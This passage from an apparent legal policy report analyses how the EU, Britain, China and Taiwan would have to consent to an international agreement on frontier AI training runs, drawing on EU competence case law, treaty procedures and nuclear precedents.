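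Under Article 3(2), the Union has exclusive competence and must act alone if a legislative act provides for the agreement, if the Union needs the agreement to exercise an internal power, or if the agreement may affect common rules or alter their scope. The last condition nearly repeats the fourth ground in Article 216(1), so the Union will usually claim exclusive competence when it relies on that ground.

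According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the signing* (2024), the Union relied on the fourth ground to negotiate the Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first binding treaty on the subject. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU.

### When an agreement may affect common rules

The test comes from a 1971 judgment known as ERTA, named after a planned European agreement on the working hours of lorry crews. The European Community, the Union's predecessor, had adopted a regulation on the same subject in 1969. The Court held that once common rules exist, member states may no longer accept obligations to non-member countries that affect those rules. The Commission, which had brought the case, still lost because the member states had begun negotiating before the regulation existed, and changing negotiators late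 could have wrecked the talks. Article 3(2) now codifies the doctrine, as the legal blog EU Law Analysis (2017) notes.

Later rulings made the test easier for the Union to meet. EU rules need only already cover the agreement's area "to a large extent", as the Court of Justice of the EU put it in *Opinion Marrakesh Treaty* (2017). That treaty requires countries to allow accessible copies of books for blind people. EU law at the time let each member state decide whether to permit such copies, but any exception had to fit within a harmonised copyright directive. The Court found that this limited freedom did not leave member states the power to make the treaty themselves.

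A 2014 case on green electricity may be a closer parallel for AI. Italy would recognise Swiss certificates for renewable power only if the two countries had an agreement. An EU directive already governed such certificates among member states, and the Court held that only the Union could extend the system to a non-member country. A member state that agreed to accept British safety tests in place of tests under the AI Act would face the same objection.

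Member states have an established exception where both the EU rules and the agreement set only minimum standards, because a state can then meet the stricter of the two without breaching the other. This probably helps them little with AI, because the AI Act mostly sets fully harmonised rules, which leave no room for stricter national rules on the matters they cover.

The Court of Justice of the EU takes into account how EU law is likely to develop, but there is a dispute about when future rules begin to count. In the proceedings that led to the Court's *Opinion 1/19 Istanbul Convention* (2021), about a treaty on violence against women, the Council (which consists of ministers from the member states and is separate from the Council of Europe) argued that future rules count only once the Commission has proposed them. The Commission thought it could be enough that the EU treaties allow for such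 rules. The Court decided the case without settling the point. If the Council is right, a Commission proposal to limit training runs would strengthen the Union's claim to negotiate the cap clause even before the proposal became law.

### From mandate to conclusion

Article 218 TFEU sets the procedure. The AI convention went through every stage:

| Step | Who acts | AI convention |
|---|---|---|
| Opening negotiations | Council, on the Commission's recommendation | 21 November 2022 |
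| Negotiating | Commission, consulting a committee of national officials | Until March 2024 |
| Authorising signature | Council, on the Commission's proposal | 28 August 2024 |
| Signing | Commission, for the Union | 5 September 2024 |
| Giving consent | European Parliament | 11 March 2026 |
| Concluding | Council | 21 April 2026 |
| Ratifying | Union | 15 May 2026 |

The Council of the European Union authorised talks on the Council of Europe's AI convention nine days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Union ratified the convention almost three and a half years later, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. That is long enough for a compute threshold to become obsolete.

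The Council normally decides by qualified majority, which requires at least 55% of the member states, representing at least 65% of the Union's population. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the conclusion* (2025) explains that Parliament's consent was necessary because the convention covers a field in which Parliament shares the power to legislate. Parliament approved the convention by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, as the European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records. Parliament can approve or reject a text at this stage but cannot amend it.

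Two paragraphs of Article 218 would matter once the sample agreement was in force. Under paragraph 7, the Council may let the Commission approve changes on the Union's behalf if the agreement has a simplified amendment procedure. The parties could use this to keep the 10^26 FLOP reporting threshold up to date. Under paragraph 9, before a body set up by an agreement takes a decision with legal effects, the Council must adopt the Union's position, acting on a proposal from the Commission. If the cap clause's joint body had to approve individual runs, a company might have to wait for the Council's decision before the body could vote.

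The Court can also review an agreement before the Union is bound. Under Article 218(11), a member state, the Parliament, the Council or the Commission may request an opinion on whether the Union has the competence to make the agreement and whether the agreement's terms are compatible with the EU treaties. If the opinion is adverse, the agreement cannot enter into force unless the parties amend it or the member states revise the treaties. In 2017 such an opinion blocked an agreement with Canada on sharing air passengers' data, because parts of it were incompatible with the rights to privacy and data protection.

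For something as novel as the cap clause, an early request for the Court's opinion would be sensible, but getting one takes time. Parliament asked for Opinion 1/19 in July 2019 and received it in October 2021. It had also asked too late to get a complete answer. The Union had signed more than two years earlier, so the Court refused to consider whether the Council had been allowed to split its decision on signature in two.

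### Council Decision 2026/1080

The Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), which concluded the AI convention, is the best evidence of how the Union's institutions currently divide power over AI agreements. It is based on Article 114 TFEU, which allows the Union to harmonise national laws for the internal market and is also the main basis of the AI Act. The Council found that the convention coincides "to a large extent" with the Act and other EU law, so the Union's competence was exclusive and only the Union should join.

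Much of that overlap was deliberate, because the Union negotiated to keep the convention consistent with the AI Act. Both exclude national security and largely exclude research and development before an AI system is available for use. The convention also sets general principles and leaves each party considerable choice in applying them to companies. A treaty with fixed duties on training runs would match the Act much less closely.

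Portugal disputed the finding even for this text. In a statement printed in the Council of the EU's *End of written procedure* (2024), it argued that the convention covers shared competences, particularly on matters that the AI Act leaves out. It also noted that the national security exclusion is incomplete, because under the convention such activities are still expected to respect international law and democratic institutions. The Council authorised signature with 24 delegations in favour and three abstaining.

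The decision to conclude the convention states that, under Article 4(2) TEU, national security is the sole responsibility of each member state, and it instructs the Commission not to discuss or take positions on it in the Conference of the Parties, the convention's governing body. A Commission official with the same instructions would have to stay silent whenever the sample agreement's joint body considered a military run.

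The longest argument was about votes. If the Union joined alone with one vote, it would have the same weight as Andorra. The Council wants the Union to have 27 votes, one for each member state. If the other parties refuse, the Commission should propose that the Union empower its member states to join as well. France insisted on this fallback in 2024, when the Commission would promise only to "consider other appropriate courses of action". The Commission included the fallback in its own proposal in 2025.

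The parties to a frontier AI agreement would probably have the same argument. The United States and China would be unlikely to accept 27 European votes in a body that approves the largest training runs. If the member states joined individually to gain more influence, the Union would have a more complicated agreement for political reasons, not because of the division of competence.

Exclusive competence also limits which states can bring the convention into force. Five signatories must ratify, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. The Union is not a member, and its 27 member states cannot ratify unless it empowers them, so the three must come from the Council's other 19 members. By September 2026 none of those 19 had ratified, and the Union was still the only signatory that had, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026).

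Recital 8 limits the decision's value as a precedent. It says that the institutions should assess the division of competences for any later agreement, "including in the area of AI", in light of that agreement's specific features. Recitals are explanatory and cannot change the EU treaties, so the Union will still have exclusive competence wherever Article 3(2) creates it. But member states can cite recital 8 against any claim that the Union already controls AI diplomacy.

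### Who could accept the reporting and sharing clauses

The AI Act already requires developers to notify the Commission of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the figure in the reporting clause. EU rules therefore appear to cover the area to a large extent.

But the Act mainly governs models that a company places on the EU market, wherever the company trained them, while the clause covers training runs on a party's territory, whatever happens to the model afterwards. If a company trains a model in Texas and sells it in Germany, the Act applies to the model, but the United States would have to report the run. If a company trains a model in France solely for research, the clause covers the run, but the Act may not apply.

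The Union probably still has exclusive competence for commercial runs. In the Marrakesh case the Court did not require an agreement to match the Union's existing rules perfectly, and most companies that pay for a run above 10^26 FLOP will want to sell the result in Europe. If member states made separate reporting agreements with different definitions of a training run, the differences could easily interfere with the Commission's supervision under the Act. This argument does not hold for runs by defence ministries or intelligence agencies. Since the clause covers "every training run", the Union could not accept it alone without an exception for national security.

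The Union also has partial authority over sharing model information. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, and it empowers the Commission to enforce that duty, so a member state has little room to promise foreign governments the results of those evaluations. The Act's confidentiality rule determines whether the Commission may share them.

Other test results come from national bodies. France has its own AI evaluation institute, and both France and the EU were founding members of the network of government AI safety institutes launched in 2024. If the French institute finds on its own initiative that a model helps with cyberattacks, France has a good argument that the result belongs to its security work. Article 346 TFEU also lets a member state withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. An agreement that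 promised other governments all European test results would therefore need the member states to join.

### Who could accept a cap on training

The case for exclusive EU competence is much weaker for the clause capping training runs. The AI Act sets conditions for selling and using AI and prohibits certain practices, but it does not limit the size of a training run. It also excludes research and development before a model reaches the market. Germany could forbid training runs of 10^27 FLOP on its territory and still admit a model trained elsewhere with that much computing power. Such a ban would probably not affect any common EU rule.

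The Commission could answer that a cap determines which models reach the market, and that the Court considers the whole area, including its likely development. But this would be a very broad reading of Article 3(2). Portugal's objection was a minority view when the convention and the Act had similar exclusions, but it would be much stronger against a treaty that regulated what the Act deliberately left unregulated.

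Even without exclusive competence, the Union might have a shared power to agree to the cap under the second ground in Article 216(1), together with Article 114. It would need to show that the cap served the internal market by removing real obstacles to trade or appreciable distortions of competition. In 2000 the Court annulled a directive on tobacco advertising because Article 114 gives no general power to regulate the market. But Article 114 can support an outright ban. In 2004 the Court upheld an EU ban on selling oral tobacco, after several member states had introduced their own.

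For the cap, the argument would be that companies would move their largest data centres to whichever member state allowed the largest runs. This argument is plausible if some governments are about to legislate and others are not, but weaker if no member state has planned a cap and the Union wants one only because a treaty requires it. Article 352 TFEU is a last resort. It allows the Union to act towards the EU treaties' objectives where those treaties provide no specific power, but it requires a unanimous Council and Parliament's consent.

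### Chips, foreign policy and national security

Governments that enforce a cap would probably also want to keep AI chips away from countries that refuse to join. An agreement on chip exports falls under the common commercial policy in Article 207 TFEU, an exclusive Union competence, even when the motive is security. In 1995 the Court ruled that Germany's refusal to license the export of an industrial furnace to Libya was a matter of trade policy, although Germany had refused for security reasons. EU law still allowed Germany to restrict the export on grounds of public security.

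National authorities still issue the licences under the EU's Dual-Use Regulation, which covers goods with both civil and military uses. The regulation also lets member states control goods that are not on the common list. The Netherlands used this power in 2023 to require licences for some of the machines that the Dutch company ASML sells to chipmakers. A foreign government that negotiates an agreement on chips with the Union therefore also needs the Dutch government to carry out important parts of it.

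In its resolution *Opportunities and challenges presented by a comprehensive artificial intelligence strategy* (2026), the European Parliament called for a targeted revision of the Dual-Use Regulation to cover advanced AI more fully. It also asked the Commission to work towards minimum worldwide protections against the most serious AI risks. The resolution does not bind the Commission or give it a mandate to negotiate.

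The EU's power over trade policy does not cover the rest of the sample agreement. EU Law Analysis reports that, in the Marrakesh case, the Court held that copyright rules without a specific link to international trade are not part of the common commercial policy. A limit on computation inside a data centre applies whether or not anything crosses a border.

The common foreign and security policy is another possible legal basis. It covers all areas of foreign policy and all questions of the Union's security, and Article 37 TEU lets the Union conclude agreements under it. The Council generally decides unanimously. Parliament must be kept informed but need not consent if the agreement falls exclusively under this policy. The Court has only limited jurisdiction. Member states keep their own foreign policies, so an agreement on this basis would not stop France from making its own.

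The choice between these bases depends on the agreement's main purpose and content. The Commission's proposal on concluding the AI convention restates the rule that the legal basis must match the predominant purpose when any other is incidental. An agreement can have several bases if its purposes are inseparable and equally important, provided the procedures for those bases are compatible. In 2018 the Court annulled a Council decision under a partnership agreement with Kazakhstan because the Council had added a foreign policy basis, and with it a requirement of unanimity. The agreement mostly concerned trade and development, and its few provisions on foreign policy did not justify the addition.

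The sample agreement could rest on either Article 114 or the Union's foreign policy powers, depending on its main aim. Article 114 would be the natural basis, and a qualified majority would be enough, if the agreement mainly sought to protect the public from unsafe commercial models. If its main aim were to stop great powers from racing for military advantage, foreign policy would fit better and one government could block it. Drafters can influence which basis applies, but not through the preamble alone, because the Court looks at what the clauses do.

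National security limits all these routes, though less completely than Article 4(2) TEU might suggest. In 2020 the Court held that EU privacy law applied to a British requirement that telecoms companies hand data to intelligence agencies, because the requirement placed duties on private companies, even though its aim was national security. A member state therefore could not remove all commercial training runs from EU law by calling its reporting rules a security measure. But the AI Act's exclusion extends beyond the government's own activities to any AI system used exclusively for national security, even if a private contractor operates it.

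### What a mixed agreement costs

Both the Union and its member states would almost certainly have to join the sample agreement as currently worded, making it what lawyers call a mixed agreement. Its coverage of military runs would be enough to require this, because the Union has no power to make commitments about them.

Where the Union and its member states share competence, the Union may conclude an agreement without them if a qualified majority in the Council supports doing so. *Brexit*, a note by the law firm Elvinger Hoss, describes the Court's 2017 opinion that the Union could not conclude a trade agreement with Singapore by itself because parts of it fell under shared competence. Later that year, however, in a case on international rail transport, the Court explained that the Council had lacked a majority for the Union to act alone in the Singapore case. The Union could conclude the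 cap clause, limited to civilian runs, without its member states if Article 114 supports it and the Council has the majority.

The main drawback of a mixed agreement is delay. The Union signed its trade agreement with Canada in October 2016, after the Belgian region of Wallonia had delayed it. Most of the agreement has applied provisionally since September 2017, but years later several member states had still not ratified it. The Union took six years after signature to ratify the Istanbul Convention, the subject of Opinion 1/19, compared with 20 months for the AI convention.

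Part of the delay over the Istanbul Convention came from the Council's practice of waiting for a "common accord", meaning that every member state had agreed to be bound in the areas under its own control. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled that the Council may choose to wait but may not make unanimity a condition of proceeding. A qualified majority can end the discussion at any time. The Union can therefore join an agreement before a reluctant member state does, but the agreement then has a gap wherever that state's own powers matter. Under the reporting clause, the military runs of the member state with the most to hide could go unreported.

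Mixed agreements also make it less clear whether the Union or its member states are responsible for each obligation. The Union may attach a declaration of its powers, but the declaration can be wrong. When Euratom, the European atomic energy community, joined an international convention on nuclear safety, the Council declared that Euratom had powers only over matters such as radiation protection and emergency information. The Court annulled part of the declaration because it understated Euratom's powers, Nuclear Engineering International reported. If an AI developer in Ireland failed to report a large run under such an agreement, the United States would need to know whether to complain to Ireland or the Union, and the answer could change a few years later.

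Member states are not free to act alone within a mixed agreement, which both they and the Union join. In 2010 the Court of Justice ruled that Sweden had breached its duty of sincere cooperation by proposing on its own to add a chemical to a pollution treaty while the Union was still working out a common position. A member state that proposed a lower cap on training compute in an AI agreement's joint body, without waiting for the others, would risk breaching the same duty.

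### The nuclear precedent

The closest precedent for dividing authority over a frontier AI agreement between the Union and its member states is Ruling 1/78, on a draft convention to protect nuclear material against theft and sabotage. The law report, *Draft Convention of the International Atomic Energy Agency on the Physical Protection* (Court of Justice of the European Communities, 1978), records that the member states proposed to join the convention without Euratom. Their argument was reasonable, since guarding nuclear sites and prosecuting thieves are tasks for national authorities.

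The Court disagreed because Euratom had its own powers over nuclear materials, including safeguards to ensure that users did not divert them from their declared purpose. The member states could join the convention only if Euratom also joined for the matters within its powers. Euratom and the member states would have to cooperate closely to negotiate the convention and carry it out.

Euratom's reporting clause is its closest parallel to AI. Under Article 78 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016), anyone who sets up or operates certain nuclear installations must declare their basic technical characteristics to the Commission. A duty on data centre operators to declare their chips would work in much the same way. In both fields, European officials supervise civilian activity, while national governments keep control of military activity.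 Euratom's safeguards do not cover materials for defence, just as the AI Act does not cover systems exclusively for national security.

The Court also thought that Euratom and its member states did not have to explain their exact division of powers to the other parties, because it was an internal matter and could change over time. The other parties needed to know only that a division existed. This would make a mixed AI agreement easier to draft, because the negotiators could leave open who controls test results or approves a run. But that omission might be a disadvantage to the other parties in a dispute.

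The practical arrangements remained complicated after the ruling. Two months later the British energy secretary, Tony Benn, told Parliament that the Community had to join its member states in accepting the convention, but that the Commission's exact role was undecided (Hansard, 1979). The Commission represented Euratom in the final talks in Vienna that October, according to the European Commission's *Participation Euratom in the International Convention* (1979). Nearly three decades later, the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 19 December 2007* (2007) approved Euratom's accession to the convention, which by then also covered nuclear facilities.

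Euratom is a limited precedent for AI because it has its own treaty, with detailed powers over nuclear material, whereas the Union's powers over AI come mostly from a general article on the internal market. Article 103 of the Euratom Treaty also requires member states to send the Commission their draft agreements on nuclear matters, and gives it a month to object to clauses that would impede the treaty. No equivalent rule exists for AI, so the Commission might learn of a member state's arrangement with a foreign testing institute only after the two had signed it.

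### Why the Commission may not sign a memorandum alone

A non-binding memorandum does not necessarily avoid these requirements, even though Article 218 governs binding agreements. Article 17 TEU makes the Commission responsible for representing the Union abroad, except in foreign and security policy. The Commission relied on that role in 2013, when it signed a non-binding text with Switzerland about a Swiss financial contribution after Croatia joined the Union. The Council sued because it had approved the negotiations but not the signature.

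In Case C-660/13, decided in 2016, the Court annulled the Commission's decision to sign. Before the Union signs a text, binding or not, its interests in its relations with the other country must be weighed. That is policy-making, which Article 16 TEU gives to the Council. The Commission's power to represent the Union does not include deciding its policy, and permission to negotiate does not amount to approval of the result.

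The Commission would need the Council's approval of the text before promising to give the United States or China figures on large training runs, even if the text said that it created no legal obligations. This rule is stricter than the American one, which lets a single department sign a non-binding text. Commission officials may still meet foreign experts and compare testing methods, since ordinary working contacts do not commit the Union to a policy.

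## Treaty-making in the United Kingdom, China and Taiwan

The United Kingdom stopped sharing its treaty powers with the European Union when it left in 2020. Its ministers can now make most treaties on their own, and Parliament's main power is to object before ratification. In China, the legislature votes on important agreements, but the Communist Party's leadership decides first. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and has an ordinary democratic treaty procedure, but few governments will sign treaties with it.

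### The prerogative in Britain

British ministers make treaties under the royal prerogative, powers that monarchs once exercised personally and ministers now exercise in the Crown's name. No statute grants this power. Ministers can open talks without a mandate from Parliament, whereas the European Commission must get one from the Council.

The courts accept this freedom because a treaty alone does not change domestic law. If it did, ministers could legislate by making a treaty. In 1878 a Belgian mail ship, the *Parlement Belge*, collided with a tug at Dover. Britain had agreed with Belgium to give such ships the immunity of warships, but the judge let the tug's owners sue, because the Crown could not remove a private right without an Act of Parliament. The appeal court reversed the decision for a different reason and did not reject the principle. The Supreme Court relied on it in the *Miller*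 case in 2017, holding that ministers needed an Act to give notice to leave the EU, since leaving would remove rights that people held under domestic law.

Ministers could therefore ratify the cap clause on their own, but officials would need an Act of Parliament before they could stop a company's training run. British governments normally get such legislation passed before they ratify, so the bill is likely to take longer than the treaty. The date of signature is a poor guide to when Britain will ratify. Britain signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in September 2024 and had not ratified it two years later.

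### Twenty-one sitting days

Under the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010*, a minister must lay a treaty before Parliament, with an explanatory memorandum, and wait 21 sitting days before ratifying it. Only days when both Houses sit count, so the wait lasts five or six weeks, or longer if there is a recess. According to the Act's official notes, the procedure follows the Ponsonby Rule, a convention that governments had observed since 1924.

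If the House of Commons votes against ratification, the minister can lay a statement of reasons, which starts another 21-day period. The Commons can object repeatedly and so block a treaty indefinitely. The House of Lords can only require the minister to explain why the treaty should still be ratified. In January 2024 the Lords voted that ministers should not ratify the new Rwanda agreement until it had more safeguards, and ministers ratified it that April.

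The government can ratify a treaty without a vote in either House if neither objects within 21 sitting days. The Commons has never used its power to block one. PoliticsHome's *Our Parliament has little influence over UK treaties* calls Britain an international outlier and cites the agreement on the Chagos Islands, which Britain agreed in 2025 to hand to Mauritius. The government also controls most of the Commons timetable, so opponents may not even get a debate in that period. A compulsory vote would fix that, but a government with a majority would usually win it.

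The Act has gaps that matter for an AI agreement. A minister who thinks a case exceptional can skip the 21 days. The Act does not define "exceptional", and the only restriction, as UK Parliament notes, is that neither House must have already voted against ratification. A government could use this power after a serious AI incident. The waiting period applies only to treaties that need ratification or a similar formal step, so it does not cover treaties that bind on signature.

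The Act's definition of "treaty" also excludes decisions made under a treaty, unless they amend it. If the cap clause's joint body approved a run above 10^27 FLOP, ministers would not have to lay the decision before Parliament. A change to the ceiling itself would probably count as an amendment if the treaty text stated the number, but probably not if the treaty let the joint body set the number from the start.

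A memorandum creates no obligation under international law, so ministers do not use the treaty prerogative and the 21 days never start. Nor does it need an Act, because it leaves domestic law unchanged. Parliament learned of the 2024 UK–US memorandum on AI testing from a ministerial statement made after the signing (reproduced by Parallel Parliament). Ministers could agree the reporting clause as a memorandum within weeks, but they could then pass on only figures that they already held or that companies volunteered.

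### Who decides in China

China's Constitution divides treaty-making among three bodies. The State Council, the central government, concludes treaties. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify or abrogate treaties and "important agreements". The President then ratifies them according to the Standing Committee's decision. The full Congress has nearly 3,000 members and meets once a year, while the Standing Committee has about 170 and usually meets every two months.

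China's law on the procedure for concluding treaties, *中华人民共和国缔结条约程序法* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 1990), sets out the details. The Foreign Ministry, or another department working with it, recommends negotiations and drafts the Chinese text. The State Council approves the draft, and must approve it again if the talks require major changes. A foreign delegation that wins a large concession can therefore expect a delay while its counterparts consult the State Council.

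China can also make an agreement in the name of a single department. The department decides whether the subject lies within its powers, but it must refer matters to the State Council if they are of major importance or also concern other departments. The science ministry could probably agree with a foreign counterpart to compare testing methods. A promise to hand over test results on cyberattacks would also concern the security agencies, so the decision would go to the State Council.

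The 1990 law left further rules to the State Council, which took more than thirty years to issue them. Chang (2024), in *The Core of Observing the Conclusion of Treaties and Agreements*, a commentary from a Taiwanese research society, reports that the government published draft regulations for comment in 2017 and then said nothing more about them. In October 2022 it released a different text, the Measures for the Administration of Conclusion of Treaties, without explanation, and this took effect in January 2023.

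Xinhua's *China rolls out regulations on concluding treaties* (2022) summarises the new rules. Before officials conclude a treaty that involves vital national interests in politics, diplomacy, the economy, society or security, they should report it to the Communist Party's Central Committee. Government lawyers must review the text before signature and consult the Ministry of Justice if the text conflicts with Chinese law or existing treaties. Local governments may not make treaties without special authority, so Shanghai is less free than California to sign binding agreements.

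The duty to report to the Party matters most for frontier AI. A cap on the largest training runs involves national security and the economy, and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress rarely rejects what the Party leadership has endorsed. Foreign negotiators should therefore treat the Party's decision as China's consent in practice, even though China is not legally bound until ratification.

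### Where the cap clause would fall

Article 7 of the 1990 law lists the agreements that must go to the Standing Committee:

- political treaties, such as treaties of friendship or peace
- agreements on territory and borders
- agreements on judicial assistance and extradition
- agreements whose terms differ from Chinese law
- agreements that the parties have decided to make subject to ratification
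- other agreements that require ratification

The 2022 rules specify ten types of agreement. Agreements outside the list need at most the State Council's approval, and some need only be filed with the government after signature.

The cap clause would very probably go to the Standing Committee for ratification. The negotiators can make this certain by including a ratification clause, which puts any agreement on the list of those the Committee must ratify. A cap would probably qualify without such a clause, because mutual restraint between rival powers is close to a treaty "of a political nature". The argument that a cap is inconsistent with Chinese law is weaker, because no Chinese statute guarantees a right to train a model of any size.

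Which body decides on the reporting and sharing clauses depends on how they are drafted. The State Council could probably approve a purely technical exchange of figures. But if a clause required transfers forbidden by China's limits on sending data abroad, its terms would differ from Chinese law, and the Standing Committee would have to decide.

In China, the procedure for a multilateral agreement could depend on whether its text provides for "acceptance" or "ratification". Under Article 12 of the 1990 law, the State Council alone decides on a treaty that provides for acceptance. A foreign government that wants a Standing Committee vote therefore has reason to insist on the word "ratification".

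China recently used this procedure for an AI treaty. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the agreement creating the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The Standing Committee voted to ratify it 16 weeks later, on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). China was the first of the 38 founding members to ratify, a Foreign Ministry spokesman said in Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026).

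That was an easy case, though, because China proposed the organisation and will host it, and the spokesman described its work as practical cooperation and help for developing countries. The nuclear test ban is a less encouraging precedent. Like the cap clause, it forbids an activity that a rival might continue in secret. China and the United States signed the treaty on the same day in 1996, and nearly three decades later neither had ratified it.

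China's Constitution does not specify whether courts may apply treaties directly. Under the Foreign Relations Law of 2023, treaties may not contravene the Constitution. According to an official opinion in NPC Observer's *关于对外关系法草案合宪性涉宪性问题的研究意见* (2024), this was the first time a Chinese statute had addressed the relationship between the two. The law also prohibits carrying out a treaty in a way that harms China's sovereignty, security or public interests. Chinese officials could cite this provision to refuse a request for information about a sensitive run. Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention, the refusal would still be a breach if the treaty required the information.

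The cap clause should state that it covers Hong Kong and Macao, since a company could carry out a large training run in either territory. According to China Justice Observer's *China Promulgates Regulations for Conclusion of International Treaties* (2022), if a treaty concerns defence or foreign affairs, or by its nature must cover the whole country, Beijing notifies the two governments that it applies. For other multilateral treaties, Beijing normally asks for their comments first.

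### Why Taiwan cannot join most treaties

The government in Taipei, formally the Republic of China, held China's seat at the United Nations until October 1971. General Assembly Resolution 2758 then recognised the representatives of the People's Republic as the only lawful representatives of China. About a dozen states still have diplomatic relations with Taiwan. Most others, including the United States and Britain, deal with it unofficially.

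Taiwan cannot join most multilateral treaties because it is stopped at the last step, depositing its ratification document. Many treaties are open to "all States", and the UN Secretary-General, who receives the ratification documents for many of them, follows the General Assembly's practice on what counts as a state. In 2007 Taiwan tried to join the UN convention on discrimination against women after its parliament had approved it, but the Secretary-General refused the ratification document, citing General Assembly Resolution 2758. Taiwan later passed a statute that gives the convention effect in domestic law.

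China's new AI organisation, WAICO, would also exclude Taiwan. Any state may join, and its Council may admit other states and intergovernmental organisations as observers, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. The Chinese government, which hosts the organisation, considers Taiwan neither a state nor an intergovernmental organisation.

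Beijing argues that Taiwan is part of China and so has no legal capacity to make treaties. On this view, foreign governments that sign official agreements with Taiwan are interfering in China's internal affairs. The argument has considerable support. Nearly every government recognises the People's Republic as the only government of China, and the UN's lawyers advised in 2010 that the organisation regards Taiwan as a province without separate status. Taiwan's constitution is still that of the Republic of China, and Taipei has never formally declared a separate state.

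The main counterargument is that Resolution 2758 settled only who represents China at the UN. The resolution does not mention Taiwan or address who has sovereignty over it, and the People's Republic has never governed the island. Taiwan has also entered some international agreements despite its lack of recognition as a state. It joined the World Trade Organization in 2002, shortly after China, as a "separate customs territory", a category the organisation's rules allow. In 2010 Beijing itself made a trade agreement with Taiwan through two nominally private associations.

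The objection to Taiwan signing an AI treaty as a state is strong, but it is much weaker for a technical arrangement between unofficial offices. The cap clause falls between the two, because limiting what companies may do in their own data centres looks more like an exercise of sovereignty than cutting a tariff does. If China were a party to the talks, it could also make Taiwan's exclusion a condition of its signature.

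China's position would also cause it some difficulty, because the sample agreement covers runs on a party's "territory", which by Beijing's account includes Taiwan. China would have to report to the other parties on Taiwanese data centres that it cannot inspect. The drafters could refer instead to "facilities under a party's control", but Beijing might resist that wording too, because by accepting it Beijing would concede in writing that someone else controls the facilities in Taiwan.

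### Agreements between unofficial offices

When the United States moved its recognition to Beijing in 1979, Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act to keep practical dealings with Taiwan going. The United States conducts these dealings through the American Institute in Taiwan, a private non-profit corporation that the US government funds and directs, while Taiwan uses the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office. The Institute signs any agreement with Taiwan that US law authorises the President to make.

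The Taiwan Relations Act allows the United States to make agreements with Taiwan without recognising it diplomatically, but it gives the President no new power over AI. Under the Act, American laws that refer to foreign countries also apply to Taiwan, so a future statute authorising AI agreements with "foreign countries" would cover Taiwan unless Congress said otherwise. Agreements made through the American Institute in Taiwan must go through the same congressional review as if a government department had made them.

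The two offices have made substantial agreements. In 2013 they signed a civil nuclear agreement under section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, which went to Congress like any other such agreement and took effect in June 2014. In June 2023 they signed a trade agreement. Congress passed a law approving it by July, President Biden signed the law in August, and the agreement entered into force in December 2024.

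It is less clear whether such agreements are treaties under international law, and neither side has much reason to seek an answer. The Vienna Convention covers only agreements between states, but Article 3 preserves the legal force of agreements with "other subjects of international law". Those who count Taiwan as such a subject will regard the trade agreement as binding, but Beijing will not.

Taiwan, much like other democracies, submits important agreements to its parliament, the Legislative Yuan. Its Conclusion of Treaties Act of 2015 requires this for any agreement that affects people's rights and duties or important national interests, or that differs from existing law. The cap clause would certainly qualify. The President's party has lacked a majority in the Legislative Yuan since 2024, so the opposition would have to agree.

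Taiwan's most useful contribution to an AI agreement would probably be information about chips. Few companies there are likely to start a run of 10^26 FLOP, but Taiwanese chipmakers know how many advanced chips they have made and which customers bought them. Inspectors could use this information to check other countries' reports under the reporting clause. The offices could agree to exchange it, but only the United States would be entitled to receive it. Every other party would need its own arrangement with Taipei.

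### Inspectors without membership

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons, has inspected sites in Taiwan for more than half a century although Taiwan is not a member. The inspections rest partly on an agreement of December 1971 between the agency, the United States and the government in Taipei. The United States had the right to check how Taiwan used the nuclear material and equipment it supplied, and the agreement gave that task to the agency. The agency's board recognised Beijing as China's representative the same month.

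The agency has continued its inspections anyway. It deals with Taiwan on a non-governmental basis and lists it in its reports as "Taiwan, China". When Beijing joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, it declared Taipei's earlier ratification void, but it has not blocked the inspections.

An AI inspectorate could copy the three-way structure, with the United States as the third party, but the precedent has weaknesses. The 1971 agreement was already in place when the agency recognised the government in Beijing. An AI inspectorate would have to create a new arrangement, probably over China's objection, in an industry that matters far more to Beijing than Taiwan's power stations did.

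The United States also had a different kind of leverage over Taiwan's nuclear programme, because Taiwan depended on it for reactor fuel as well as defence. Inspectors found irregularities at a research reactor in the 1970s, but it was American pressure that ended Taiwan's secret nuclear weapons work in 1988. In AI, the United States buys Taiwan's chips, although Taiwan still relies on it for arms and chip designs.

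### Time and reversal

Consent would take a different time in each system, and leaving would be easier in some than in others.

| | Consent to a binding cap | Time | How a later government could leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Ministers, unless the Commons objects; an Act to control companies | Five or six weeks for the treaty, probably months for the Act | Ministers give notice; Parliament must repeal the Act |
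| China | Party leadership, State Council, Standing Committee | 16 weeks for the AI organisation; no result on the test ban | The Standing Committee decides again |
| Taiwan, with the United States | Legislative Yuan; in Washington, Congress | 18 months for the 2023 trade agreement | Either office gives notice |

The 2010 Act does not mention withdrawal, so a new British government could leave the cap agreement without asking Parliament, after whatever notice the treaty required. *Miller* would require Parliament's approval only if leaving changed domestic law. The Act that enforced the cap would normally stay in force, so British companies could remain bound by a cap that no longer applied to anyone else. Parliament could avoid this by making that Act lapse when the treaty ends.

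China's formal requirements for withdrawing from a treaty are stricter than Britain's. Article 19 of the 1990 law requires withdrawal to follow the same procedure as conclusion, so ending a cap that the Standing Committee had ratified would require another vote by the Committee. That requirement would not stop a leadership that had changed its mind. Foreign governments may find it more reassuring that China's leadership changes less often than their own, though it can also change its policy.

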